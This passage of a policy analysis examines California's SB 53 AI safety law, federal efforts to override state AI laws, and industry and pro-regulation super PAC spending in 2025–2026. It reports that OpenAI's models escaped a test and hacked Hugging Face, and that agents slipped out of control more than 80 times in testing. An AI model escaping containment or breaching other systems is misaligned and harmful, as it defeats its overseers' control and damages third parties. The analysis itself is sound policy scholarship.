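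So a company may go to court over a short disclosure law if it thinks the information is valuable to its rivals. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, and most of what they must publish describes safety procedures, which competitors can't do much with. Earlier disclosure laws fit this pattern, since opposition depended more on how the information could affect a business than on the cost of writing it down. But xAI was the plaintiff in both cases, so the suits may reflect its willingness to sue as much as the laws themselves.

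Colorado's law also resembles Vermont's food label in its long delay before taking effect. Two years passed between the vote and the planned start, and opponents used that time. The president's order and xAI's lawsuit both came before the law was in force. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it.

I think opposition in these cases depended mostly on what a law demanded and how many businesses it covered, and that the law's subject determined whether national politicians joined in.

 

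### Compliance in the first year

The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied the allegation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026). Disputes like this are hard for outsiders to settle because each company writes the framework the state would hold it to and can argue about what its own words meant.

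In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Nobody had died or been hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the law makes an exception for deception during some safety tests. The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

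One of Wiener's concessions probably mattered here. The late amendments counted certain incidents only if they caused harm, which excluded near misses, the events people can learn most from. An earlier draft might have covered the escape. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered it, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the older bill would have let the state begin setting up mandatory audits. Both supported SB 1047 and were judging it with hindsight, and audits that the state was still setting up might not have caught the problem in time.

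Without mandatory audits, OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. At the company's request, they agreed not to judge how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the same hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law makes this hard to find out because it exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from public records requests, and the emergency office's first summary for the legislature isn't due until January 2027. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists"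 to enforce California's AI laws.

SB 53 drew little opposition in the first half of 2026, but companies had little reason to attack a law that had cost them almost nothing. The same was true of the EU's model rules before August. KQED also cites a warning from the Future of Life Institute that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came near certain red lines. Competition alone could explain that, but a law that binds companies to what they publish gives them another reason to promise less. A company that can lower its own duties also has less need to lobby for repeal.

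### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On August 21, 2026, a year after the CEQA letter, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another organization's security and exposing its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

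The timing of OpenAI's request suggests that the hack prompted it, though the request also fits the inoculation view, since the company had fought a modest law and lived under it for eight months before asking for more. OpenAI made the request a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, when it needed to show regulators and investors that it took safety seriously. It was also already doing much of what it proposed. The company said its new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and delayed research, so it would lose little if the law required the same of everyone.

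Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties might be necessary but could also become a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller ones (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). OpenAI had raised the same concern in 2025, when it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young ones often could not.

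SB 53 may still have played a smaller part. It gave OpenAI an existing law to amend, so the company could propose a few specific changes without having to endorse a new regulatory system. Without SB 53, the same pressure might have produced a vaguer promise or a call for federal action, or just as easily a bill closer to SB 1047.

On September 9, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for approving independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the latter law covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, arguing that a Californian system would further fragment standards.

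Nine days later Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). LAist's article of the same title (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. In February, Wiener had told the conference covered by Broadband Breakfast that audit provisions might return under California's next governor. Some returned while Newsom was still in office, although rules about who may audit are a much smaller step than SB 1047's annual audits.

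These measures are evidence against a strong complacency effect among Californian politicians. Newsom's office pointed to SB 53 when critics asked about the 2024 veto, and a spokesperson said that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats changed. Officials who wanted to avoid doing more might be expected to use a modest law this way. But within days the governor was doing more, evidently because a frightening incident outweighed whatever reassurance SB 53 had provided.

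### The suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading customers and the public about both. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also accused the company of obstructing the state's investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

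The suit's stated legal grounds are California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The complaint's title page cites both laws, and Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, names the same grounds. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 could still have a supporting role. But the complaint's opening pages accuse OpenAI of unsafe testing and misleading assurances, not of failing to file a report.

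The older nuisance and competition laws had practical advantages over SB 53. The state's emergency office had said the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which OpenAI could easily pay. Under the older laws, Bonta could ask a court to make the company change how it tests its models. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major lab had identified, and said it would keep working with the attorney general on safety standards for the whole industry.

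Other plaintiffs were using general laws. Florida's attorney general had sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT and sought to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In November four nonprofits sued Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX and, despite its support for SB 53, Anthropic (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

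These cases weaken the argument that companies could have stayed safe by blocking the first AI law. California could sue OpenAI with or without SB 53. In the stake formula, this means that the chance of a costly outcome without the small rule was higher than its opponents seem to have assumed, so the rule added less to that chance. A company that faces unpredictable lawsuits under broad old statutes may even come to prefer a specific new law, much as some developers asked for public federal rules after their experience with the secret framework.

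### Is SB 53 still modest?

SB 53 was a modest win, but most of the pressure on AI companies has so far come from elsewhere, even though the suit makes it look as if the law has begun to constrain them. By the end of November 2026, SB 53 had not required a report of the most serious AI incident since the law took effect, and it was not the stated basis of the state's largest case.

That could change without a vote if Bonta started fining companies for breaking their published frameworks. It would certainly change if the legislature adopted OpenAI's amendments, because requiring monitoring and cybersecurity during training would turn a law mainly about disclosure into one that sets a safety standard. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

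To judge the two views, it makes sense to classify a law by what it required when it passed. Otherwise, whenever a modest law met opposition, anyone could defend the inoculation view by deciding that the law had never been modest. Later amendments should count as new measures, with their own costs and opponents. But if SB 53 becomes much stricter, OpenAI's 2025 warning will have been a fair prediction, even though OpenAI asked for some of the expansion.

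## The federal campaign to override state AI laws

Congress could override California's SB 53. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop the states from regulating AI. After both attempts failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to pressure the states, and in 2026 members of both parties began drafting federal rules to accompany an override of state laws. If a modest law makes its opponents more active, there should be some sign of it in this campaign.

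### Two failures in Congress

In June 2025 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to the Republicans' budget bill. According to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026), the moratorium was to last ten years, but its supporters later cut it to five and tied it to federal broadband money. They argued that state rules held back American innovation and leadership in AI. The moratorium didn't single out any state's law, and the Center for American Progress (2025) concluded that it would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to.

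The moratorium's supporters made further concessions before the vote (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*). In the last version, they tried to exempt laws on children's online safety and limited the risk of losing broadband grants to states that accepted a share of an extra $500 million. The Senate still removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

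The opposition was less firm than that margin makes it look. The Center for American Progress, which criticized the moratorium, attributed the result to how the drafters had adapted the measure to the rules for budget bills, and noted that Cruz had already pledged to bring it back. IAPP reports that senators from both parties objected to limiting state laws without a federal backstop. Senators with that objection might accept an override that came with federal rules.

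SB 53 can't have prompted this first attempt, because Wiener had not yet added the bill's publishing requirements. Opponents had plenty of other state activity to object to. Colorado had passed its broad AI Act a year earlier, and The Next Web counts fewer than 200 state AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025.

The second attempt came in November 2025, after Newsom had signed SB 53. Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of a patchwork of 50 state regimes. House Republican leaders considered putting an override into the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* (2025) describes the proposal as another ten-year override and reports that it failed. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, promised to "look for other places" for it.

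People who defended the states in these fights seldom talked about catastrophic risk. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned of a "massive blow" to state laws that protect children online, workers facing automation and people's privacy (S&P Global, 2025). SB 53 probably benefited from this focus on other issues, because an override broad enough to remove it would also have removed laws that were easier to defend to voters.

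### The order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed federal agencies to sue states, threaten their grants and look for existing federal powers that might override their laws. It also directed White House advisers to write a proposal for Congress. Bullock points out that the order didn't claim to cancel state laws, and a president generally can't do so by order.

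The only state law the signed order criticized by name was Colorado's. A draft that leaked in November had also criticized SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law" and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. Bullock thought removing these passages lowered the chance of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". Nobody outside the White House knows why they were removed, but one possible reason is that SB 53 was a poor example of burdensome regulation, since developers already published most of what it required.

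The order still put SB 53 at risk. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025). Lawyers can make a First Amendment argument against almost any transparency law, even one that is easy to obey. California also had the most to lose, having enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

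Bullock doubted that most of the legal theories would work. The main theory is that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. Andreessen Horowitz had made this argument in September 2025, using New York's RAISE Act as an example. But in a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court said that a state law generally survives this kind of challenge unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses, and the main AI safety laws don't. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard, but the FCC regulates telecommunications, and AI is not a telecommunications service.

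The threat to grants worried Bullock more. Congress had set aside $42.45 billion to extend broadband, and about half would be left over after states had paid to build their networks. The order directed Commerce to withhold that remainder from states with laws on the list. Two conservative critics of the 2025 moratorium had already pointed out that such threats are weaker against California and New York, which can afford to go without the money, than against small rural states that need it. The threat would therefore work best on states that were unlikely to have passed a frontier AI law anyway.

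### What the agencies carried out

Most of the order's deadlines passed without result.

| Instruction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Justice Department to form a task force to sue states | It formed the task force on January 9, 2026 |
| Commerce to list "onerous" state laws by March 11 | It had not published a list by June 22 |
| Commerce to attach conditions to leftover broadband money by March 11 | States were still waiting for guidance on September 30 |
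| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain by March 11 when its powers override state laws | It issued a proposal on July 1 and took comments until July 31 |
| FCC to consider a disclosure standard after Commerce published its list | It was still waiting for the list on June 22 |
| White House advisers to write a proposal for Congress | They released four pages on March 20 |

Reports conflict on whether Commerce published its list. On April 19, The Next Web wrote that Commerce had published it on the deadline and had flagged laws in California, Colorado and New York. Five days later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced it. Lawyers following the Colorado case agreed with Axios in Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). On June 22, a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (2026) said that the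 list still had not appeared and that the delay had kept the FCC from starting its own work. The Next Web was almost certainly wrong, so Commerce had not officially labeled SB 53 onerous nine months after Newsom signed it.

The broadband guidance was also repeatedly delayed. On March 6 the agency in charge announced that it needed more time, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said he expected a plan within two months. In September the agency decided to spend some of the leftover $21 billion on connecting homes and businesses that its first round had missed, and to consider other uses once it knew what that cost. The process could take around nine months, based on the schedule in Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). One outside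 estimate put the cost at between $5.6 billion and $9.3 billion, which would leave much less money to use as a threat. By the end of September six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were pressing for an answer, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

The delay may still have had some effect, as Bullock had predicted, because a state legislator who doesn't know which laws will cost the state money has a reason not to pass any.

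The FTC's proposal has little to do with safety laws. Arnold & Porter (2026) explains that the commission would pursue companies that steer their models' answers toward undisclosed goals, such as an ideological agenda. According to PPC Land (2026), the proposal targets Colorado's revised law, which replaced a broader law the state repealed.

The Justice Department's litigation also began with Colorado. On April 24, 2026, it asked to join xAI's lawsuit against the original act. Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first time since the order that the federal government had tried to have a state AI law struck down. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked enforcement completely. The Washington Legal Foundation counts this as the new task force's first win, but the department's announcement didn't mention the task force, and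 the department didn't respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the task force's work.

In its April announcement, the Justice Department (2026) said that Colorado's law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument wouldn't work against SB 53, which isn't about discrimination. In August the department took xAI's side again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). In both cases the department supported a company that had already sued, and neither case involved a frontier safety law.

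### A modest bill in Utah

The White House stopped one bill much like SB 53 with only a letter and some conversations. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, introduced House Bill 286 early in 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would have protected whistleblowers and required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. It used the same computing threshold as SB 53 and capped penalties at $1 million. A House committee approved it unanimously.

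On February 12 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". Officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop it and had not suggested any changes that would make it acceptable. The bill died in the Senate.

This is strong evidence for one part of the lightning-rod view, that opponents will attack narrow rules as well as broad ones. The White House behaved like the suspicious opponents in Volokh's account, who reject even minor proposals from a movement they distrust. It may also have worried that if a Republican state passed its own version of SB 53, it would be harder to sustain the complaint by David Sacks, then its adviser on AI, about "blue states trying to insert their woke ideology in AI models". If so, the adoption of SB 53 increased opposition to the next modest bill, at least in a state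 where the White House had influence.

However, all of this happened two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. By June the White House was setting up its own reviews of frontier models, so its attitude in February may not have lasted.

The pressure also failed to stop most states from regulating AI. Six months after Trump signed the order, Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly regulating AI, though with more targeted bills than before. On December 1, the Computer & Communications Industry Association still reported growth in state regulation (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

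### What the federal bills would require

In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had released a 291-page draft bill. Her bill would override state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, such as SB 53, but would also let federal and state attorneys general and private parties sue AI developers. Allowing these lawsuits is a much larger concession than anything in the 2025 moratorium.

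The Great American AI Act, a draft Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, went further toward a bargain. For three years, it would stop states from regulating how AI models are developed, but not how they are used. According to Trahan's office, the draft would override California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of another California law on watermarks, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. The office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and overriding it. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

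The duties in the June draft closely follow SB 53, with the same revenue threshold for developers and the same figures for defining a catastrophic risk. Each developer would have to publish a framework covering how it tests for such risks, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and manages models it uses internally. The draft also includes auditing standards, which Wiener had dropped from SB 53. Its penalties are up to $1 million for each day of violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

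Despite these tougher duties, some of the loudest objections came from people who wanted strong rules. Carson said the draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling, and his group ran advertisements against the override in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft was too weak to justify overriding state laws. A House commission on AI, whose co-chair Valerie Foushee opposed any override, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Anthropic wanted courts to read any override narrowly.

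In July Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and by December a revised version was one of three major proposals in Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Measure | Main requirements | Effect on state laws |
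|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Overrides only city and county rules |
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Similar duties, plus audits and daily penalties | Blocks rules on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger ones in force |
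| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Leaves stronger ones in force |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Leaves stronger ones in force |

None of these bills is law, and only one Republican has backed the SAFE AI Act, so the December proposals show what some members want more than what Congress will accept. Still, Trahan was offering companies a three-year break from state rules in June, and six months later Trahan's main bill offered them none.

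### Did state laws provoke the campaign?

The best evidence that SB 53 provoked its opponents comes from the White House. In September 2025, Albergotti reported that the White House saw the bill as another reason to block state AI rules, and two months later the leaked draft of the order attacked SB 53 by name. But SB 53 only added to the existing reasons for the campaign, and Colorado's law and hundreds of other bills would have kept it going without California.

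Only about 1% of the AI bills that MultiState followed in 2025 were about catastrophic risk, but frontier laws such as SB 53 probably account for more than 1% of the opposition, because they apply to the companies that can best afford a national campaign. Removing one such bill would hardly have weakened the complaint about 50 states regulating in 50 different ways. However, Andreessen Horowitz chose the RAISE Act, rather than one of the many bills about chatbots or fake images, to illustrate its constitutional argument.

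Only a disclosure law could have inspired two of the instructions in the December order, so they also help separate SB 53's effect. One asked Commerce to list laws that compel disclosure, and the other asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Bullock thought the second was probably aimed at SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Without those two state measures, the order would probably still have been issued, with its lawsuits and its attack on Colorado, but it might not have contained these instructions. Both depended on the Commerce list, which the department hadn't produced by late June. SB 53 therefore seems to have attracted some extra opposition, but that opposition had done it no visible harm.

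The Utah bill may be the exception. If the White House blocked it to stop laws like SB 53 from spreading to Republican states, then California's modest law provoked opposition to a bill in Utah, which anyone studying only California would miss.

### Did they set the terms for federal bills?

Leicht read the June draft differently, arguing that state laws had set a floor for it. The text supports this, since Obernolte and Trahan used California's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophe when they could have chosen others. By then three states had frontier laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal bill with weaker requirements would have looked like a retreat.

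The order of events also fits the view that state laws influenced the federal bills. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them, the June 2026 draft would have replaced them with duties somewhat stricter than SB 53's, and the December bills dropped the override. But Mythos, in April, and the attack on Hugging Face, in July, could also explain much of the change. The bills match state law in their thresholds, definitions and published frameworks, but the power to block a model doesn't come from SB 53 or the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul agreed to sign. State laws probably gave Congress its wording and a minimum standard, while the frightening events made members willing to go further.

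As Carson warned, a minimum standard can also become a maximum. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. That would be a rule about developing models, so if Congress had passed the June draft immediately, California could not have adopted OpenAI's proposal until 2029. The federal duties would have been stricter than SB 53 when they passed, but the states would have lost the chance to respond to an attack that happened a month later, which would have been a legal version of the complacency effect.

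State officials seem to want federal rules as long as they can keep their own. Thirty-six attorneys general had earlier written to Congress to oppose a federal override of state AI laws. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

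The two readings can both be true, because the first helps to explain the second. A company that finds state laws annoying has a reason to want a federal law instead. The Senate's near-unanimous vote in 2025 showed that an override with nothing in return would fail, so the company has to accept some federal duties in exchange. On this account, most of the pressure for a deal comes from the hundreds of other state bills, while SB 53 provides the text. SB 53 is too easy to comply with to put much pressure on anyone by itself. Food companies accepted a national disclosure rule to get rid of Vermont's labeling requirement, but an AI developer can satisfy California with a few documents and wait for better terms from Congress.

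## Election spending and public opinion, 2025–2026

A company that dislikes the legislation Congress is considering can try to change who gets elected. The largest attempt so far is Leading the Future, a super PAC network that launched on August 25, 2025. Super PACs must report their election spending, so the network's opposition is better documented than lobbying usually is.

Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in initial commitments, according to its launch announcement in Georgia CEO, *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). The first donors were Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. OpenAI was not a donor, and its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super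 PAC and that Brockman acted in a personal capacity.

Leading the Future's founders copied a method that had worked for cryptocurrency. According to *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026), a super PAC called Fairshake spent $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a crypto skeptic, and probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose crypto rules. Leading the Future's two leaders were Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican consultant.

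### Which law provoked it?

In its launch announcement, the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China overtake the United States or delay the benefits of AI, along with politicians who supported such policies, but it didn't name any law. Vlasto and Moffatt were slightly more specific in a statement that complained of a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws*).

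| Date | Event | What Leading the Future's leaders said about it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | No mention in the launch announcement |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes RAISE | No mention at launch, but they condemned it by name in November |
| July 2025 | The Senate removes the moratorium on state AI laws | No mention at launch, apart from the general complaint about a patchwork |
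| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches | |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Too late to be a reason for the launch |
| December 2025 | Hochul signs a weaker RAISE | The group supports the final law |

No American frontier safety law was in force when the network launched, so the adoption of one can't have created it. The planning started even earlier. According to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* (2025), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in initial conversations earlier that year about the need for industry-friendly AI policies.

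The network chose to begin in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio, where legislators were writing AI bills, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026). This looks like an attempt to stop laws before they passed, as we would expect from Volokh's slippery slope argument. SB 53 may therefore have contributed to the launch while it was still a pending bill, though nobody can say how much.

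SB 1047 is a more plausible reason the donors came together. Andreessen Horowitz and Conway had both fought the bill, and Leicht had warned in 2024 that its opponents would come back better organized. But if SB 1047 did unite them, that is evidence about the opposition ambitious proposals provoke, not about the effect of modest wins.

The failed moratorium gave the donors another reason to spend on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported it, and after the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, they needed to replace senators or make them more worried about reelection.

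Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, gave another explanation in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). He thought the donors were responding to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation and doubted that any of this would have happened without it. The dates only partly fit his explanation, because Anthropic did not endorse SB 53 until September and its earlier support for SB 1047 had been tentative.

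Donations continued after SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in time for the January 2026 filings. By April they had given another $25 million between them. These donations may have fulfilled earlier promises rather than reflected rising opposition, because the founders had announced commitments of more than $100 million before Newsom signed the bill.

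Other industry groups formed at about the same time. Future Caucus reports that Meta announced a super PAC for California state races one day after Leading the Future launched, and a national one soon afterwards. In October, Leading the Future started an offshoot, Build American AI, to run ads supporting federal rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

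### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future picked its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of RAISE who was running in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. This time the group's leaders named a law. In a statement to TechCrunch (*a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*), they called RAISE "a clear example of the patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would hold America back.

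The group's first advertisement against Bores, in December, attacked the bill. Six weeks later, a second advertisement attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that had a contract with the federal immigration agency. Bores said he had never worked on that contract and had quit over it. Lonsdale, one of the donors behind the advertisement, co-founded Palantir. Bores had predicted that the group would avoid the subject of AI because polls showed support for safety rules.

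By the time the second advertisement ran, Hochul had signed the weaker version of RAISE. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supports that version and spent about $8 million against Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger one.

This is some of the best evidence on how an organized opponent responds to a modest law. The group accepted the mild version of RAISE but kept opposing a politician who wanted more regulation. Both the inoculation view and the complacency effect would predict this. The group gives up little by praising the mild version while it is asking Congress to override state laws.

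The campaign also shows a drawback of asking for the large measure first, the approach the carbon tax experiments suggested. Bores asked for a strict bill and got a modest law, but opponents then campaigned against him over the original bill.

Bores lost the primary to Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to Lasher's 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First, a rival network that favors stronger rules, spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million for Bores covers spending by several groups that support regulation.

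The result did little to keep supporters of AI rules out of Congress, because Lasher had co-sponsored RAISE and also wanted a moratorium on building data centers. Dean Ball, who was then about to join OpenAI, suggested that Lasher might be worse for the industry and that Leading the Future should perhaps have backed Bores. The group's election-night statement did not mention Bores.

It is also unclear whether the group's spending caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favorite and the retiring congressman's chosen successor, and NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that the attacks helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The attacks did make Bores famous,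 but he also benefited from at least $15 million of spending in his favor, and nobody can separate the effect of that spending from the effect of the attacks.

### Did the campaign frighten other lawmakers?

In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, described the super PACs as mostly sending a message to other candidates. She pointed out that a single junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI law.

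Some evidence suggests that politicians took the campaign as a warning. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who belongs to a group of about 20 state lawmakers working on technology, called it "terrifying" and said they were all pretty nervous. Bores claimed that Democratic leaders were telling candidates in competitive races to avoid talking about AI (Gizmodo, 2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but such advice would have been a natural response to what Fairshake did in 2024.

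Priestley also said the attention had made the lawmakers want to help each other. In late 2025, Pluribus News (2025) reported that state legislators felt more emboldened as the industry's opposition intensified. Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the New York Senate's technology committee, spoke of a mandate to regulate. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill the White House had blocked, made AI money an issue in his campaign for the state Senate and won.

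These people all persisted. Legislators who quietly drop a bill seldom discuss it publicly, so public statements probably understate deterrence. Still, state lawmakers as a whole continued to regulate AI in 2026, which suggests that any deterrent effect was limited.

The weakening of RAISE is the best candidate for a real effect of this spending. Leading the Future ran its first ad in December 2025, amid rumors that Hochul was considering changes to the bill, and she made the changes that month. However, she already had SB 53 as a model to copy, and governors usually hear from an industry long before it buys television ads.

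After the primary, the threat became less credible. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* cites a person familiar with the group's strategy who thought the group was unlikely to attack another candidate that way. Kovacevich dismissed talk of a backfire as spin by the losing side. He had a point, since Bores lost, but the winner had also sponsored RAISE, and its opponents can't often spend $8 million to replace one sponsor with another.

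### Supporters organized too

Leading the Future also provoked opposition. In November 2025, former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, launched Public First to counter it. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million to help Bores and told Newsday (2026) that he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted regulation. People who use the lightning-rod view to warn against small laws tend to overlook that an aggressive campaign against a law can also provoke opposition.

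*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $40 million in total, including $20 million in February 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its donation on elections, though such a gift can free other money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network.

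Supporters of AI regulation outspent its opponents, according to a tracker run by Transformer that Gage uses. AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million as of November 6, 2026, with $44.4 million coming from groups favoring stronger rules and $27.9 million from groups favoring lighter ones. Excluding the Bores race, supporters still outspent opponents by roughly $25 million to $20 million.

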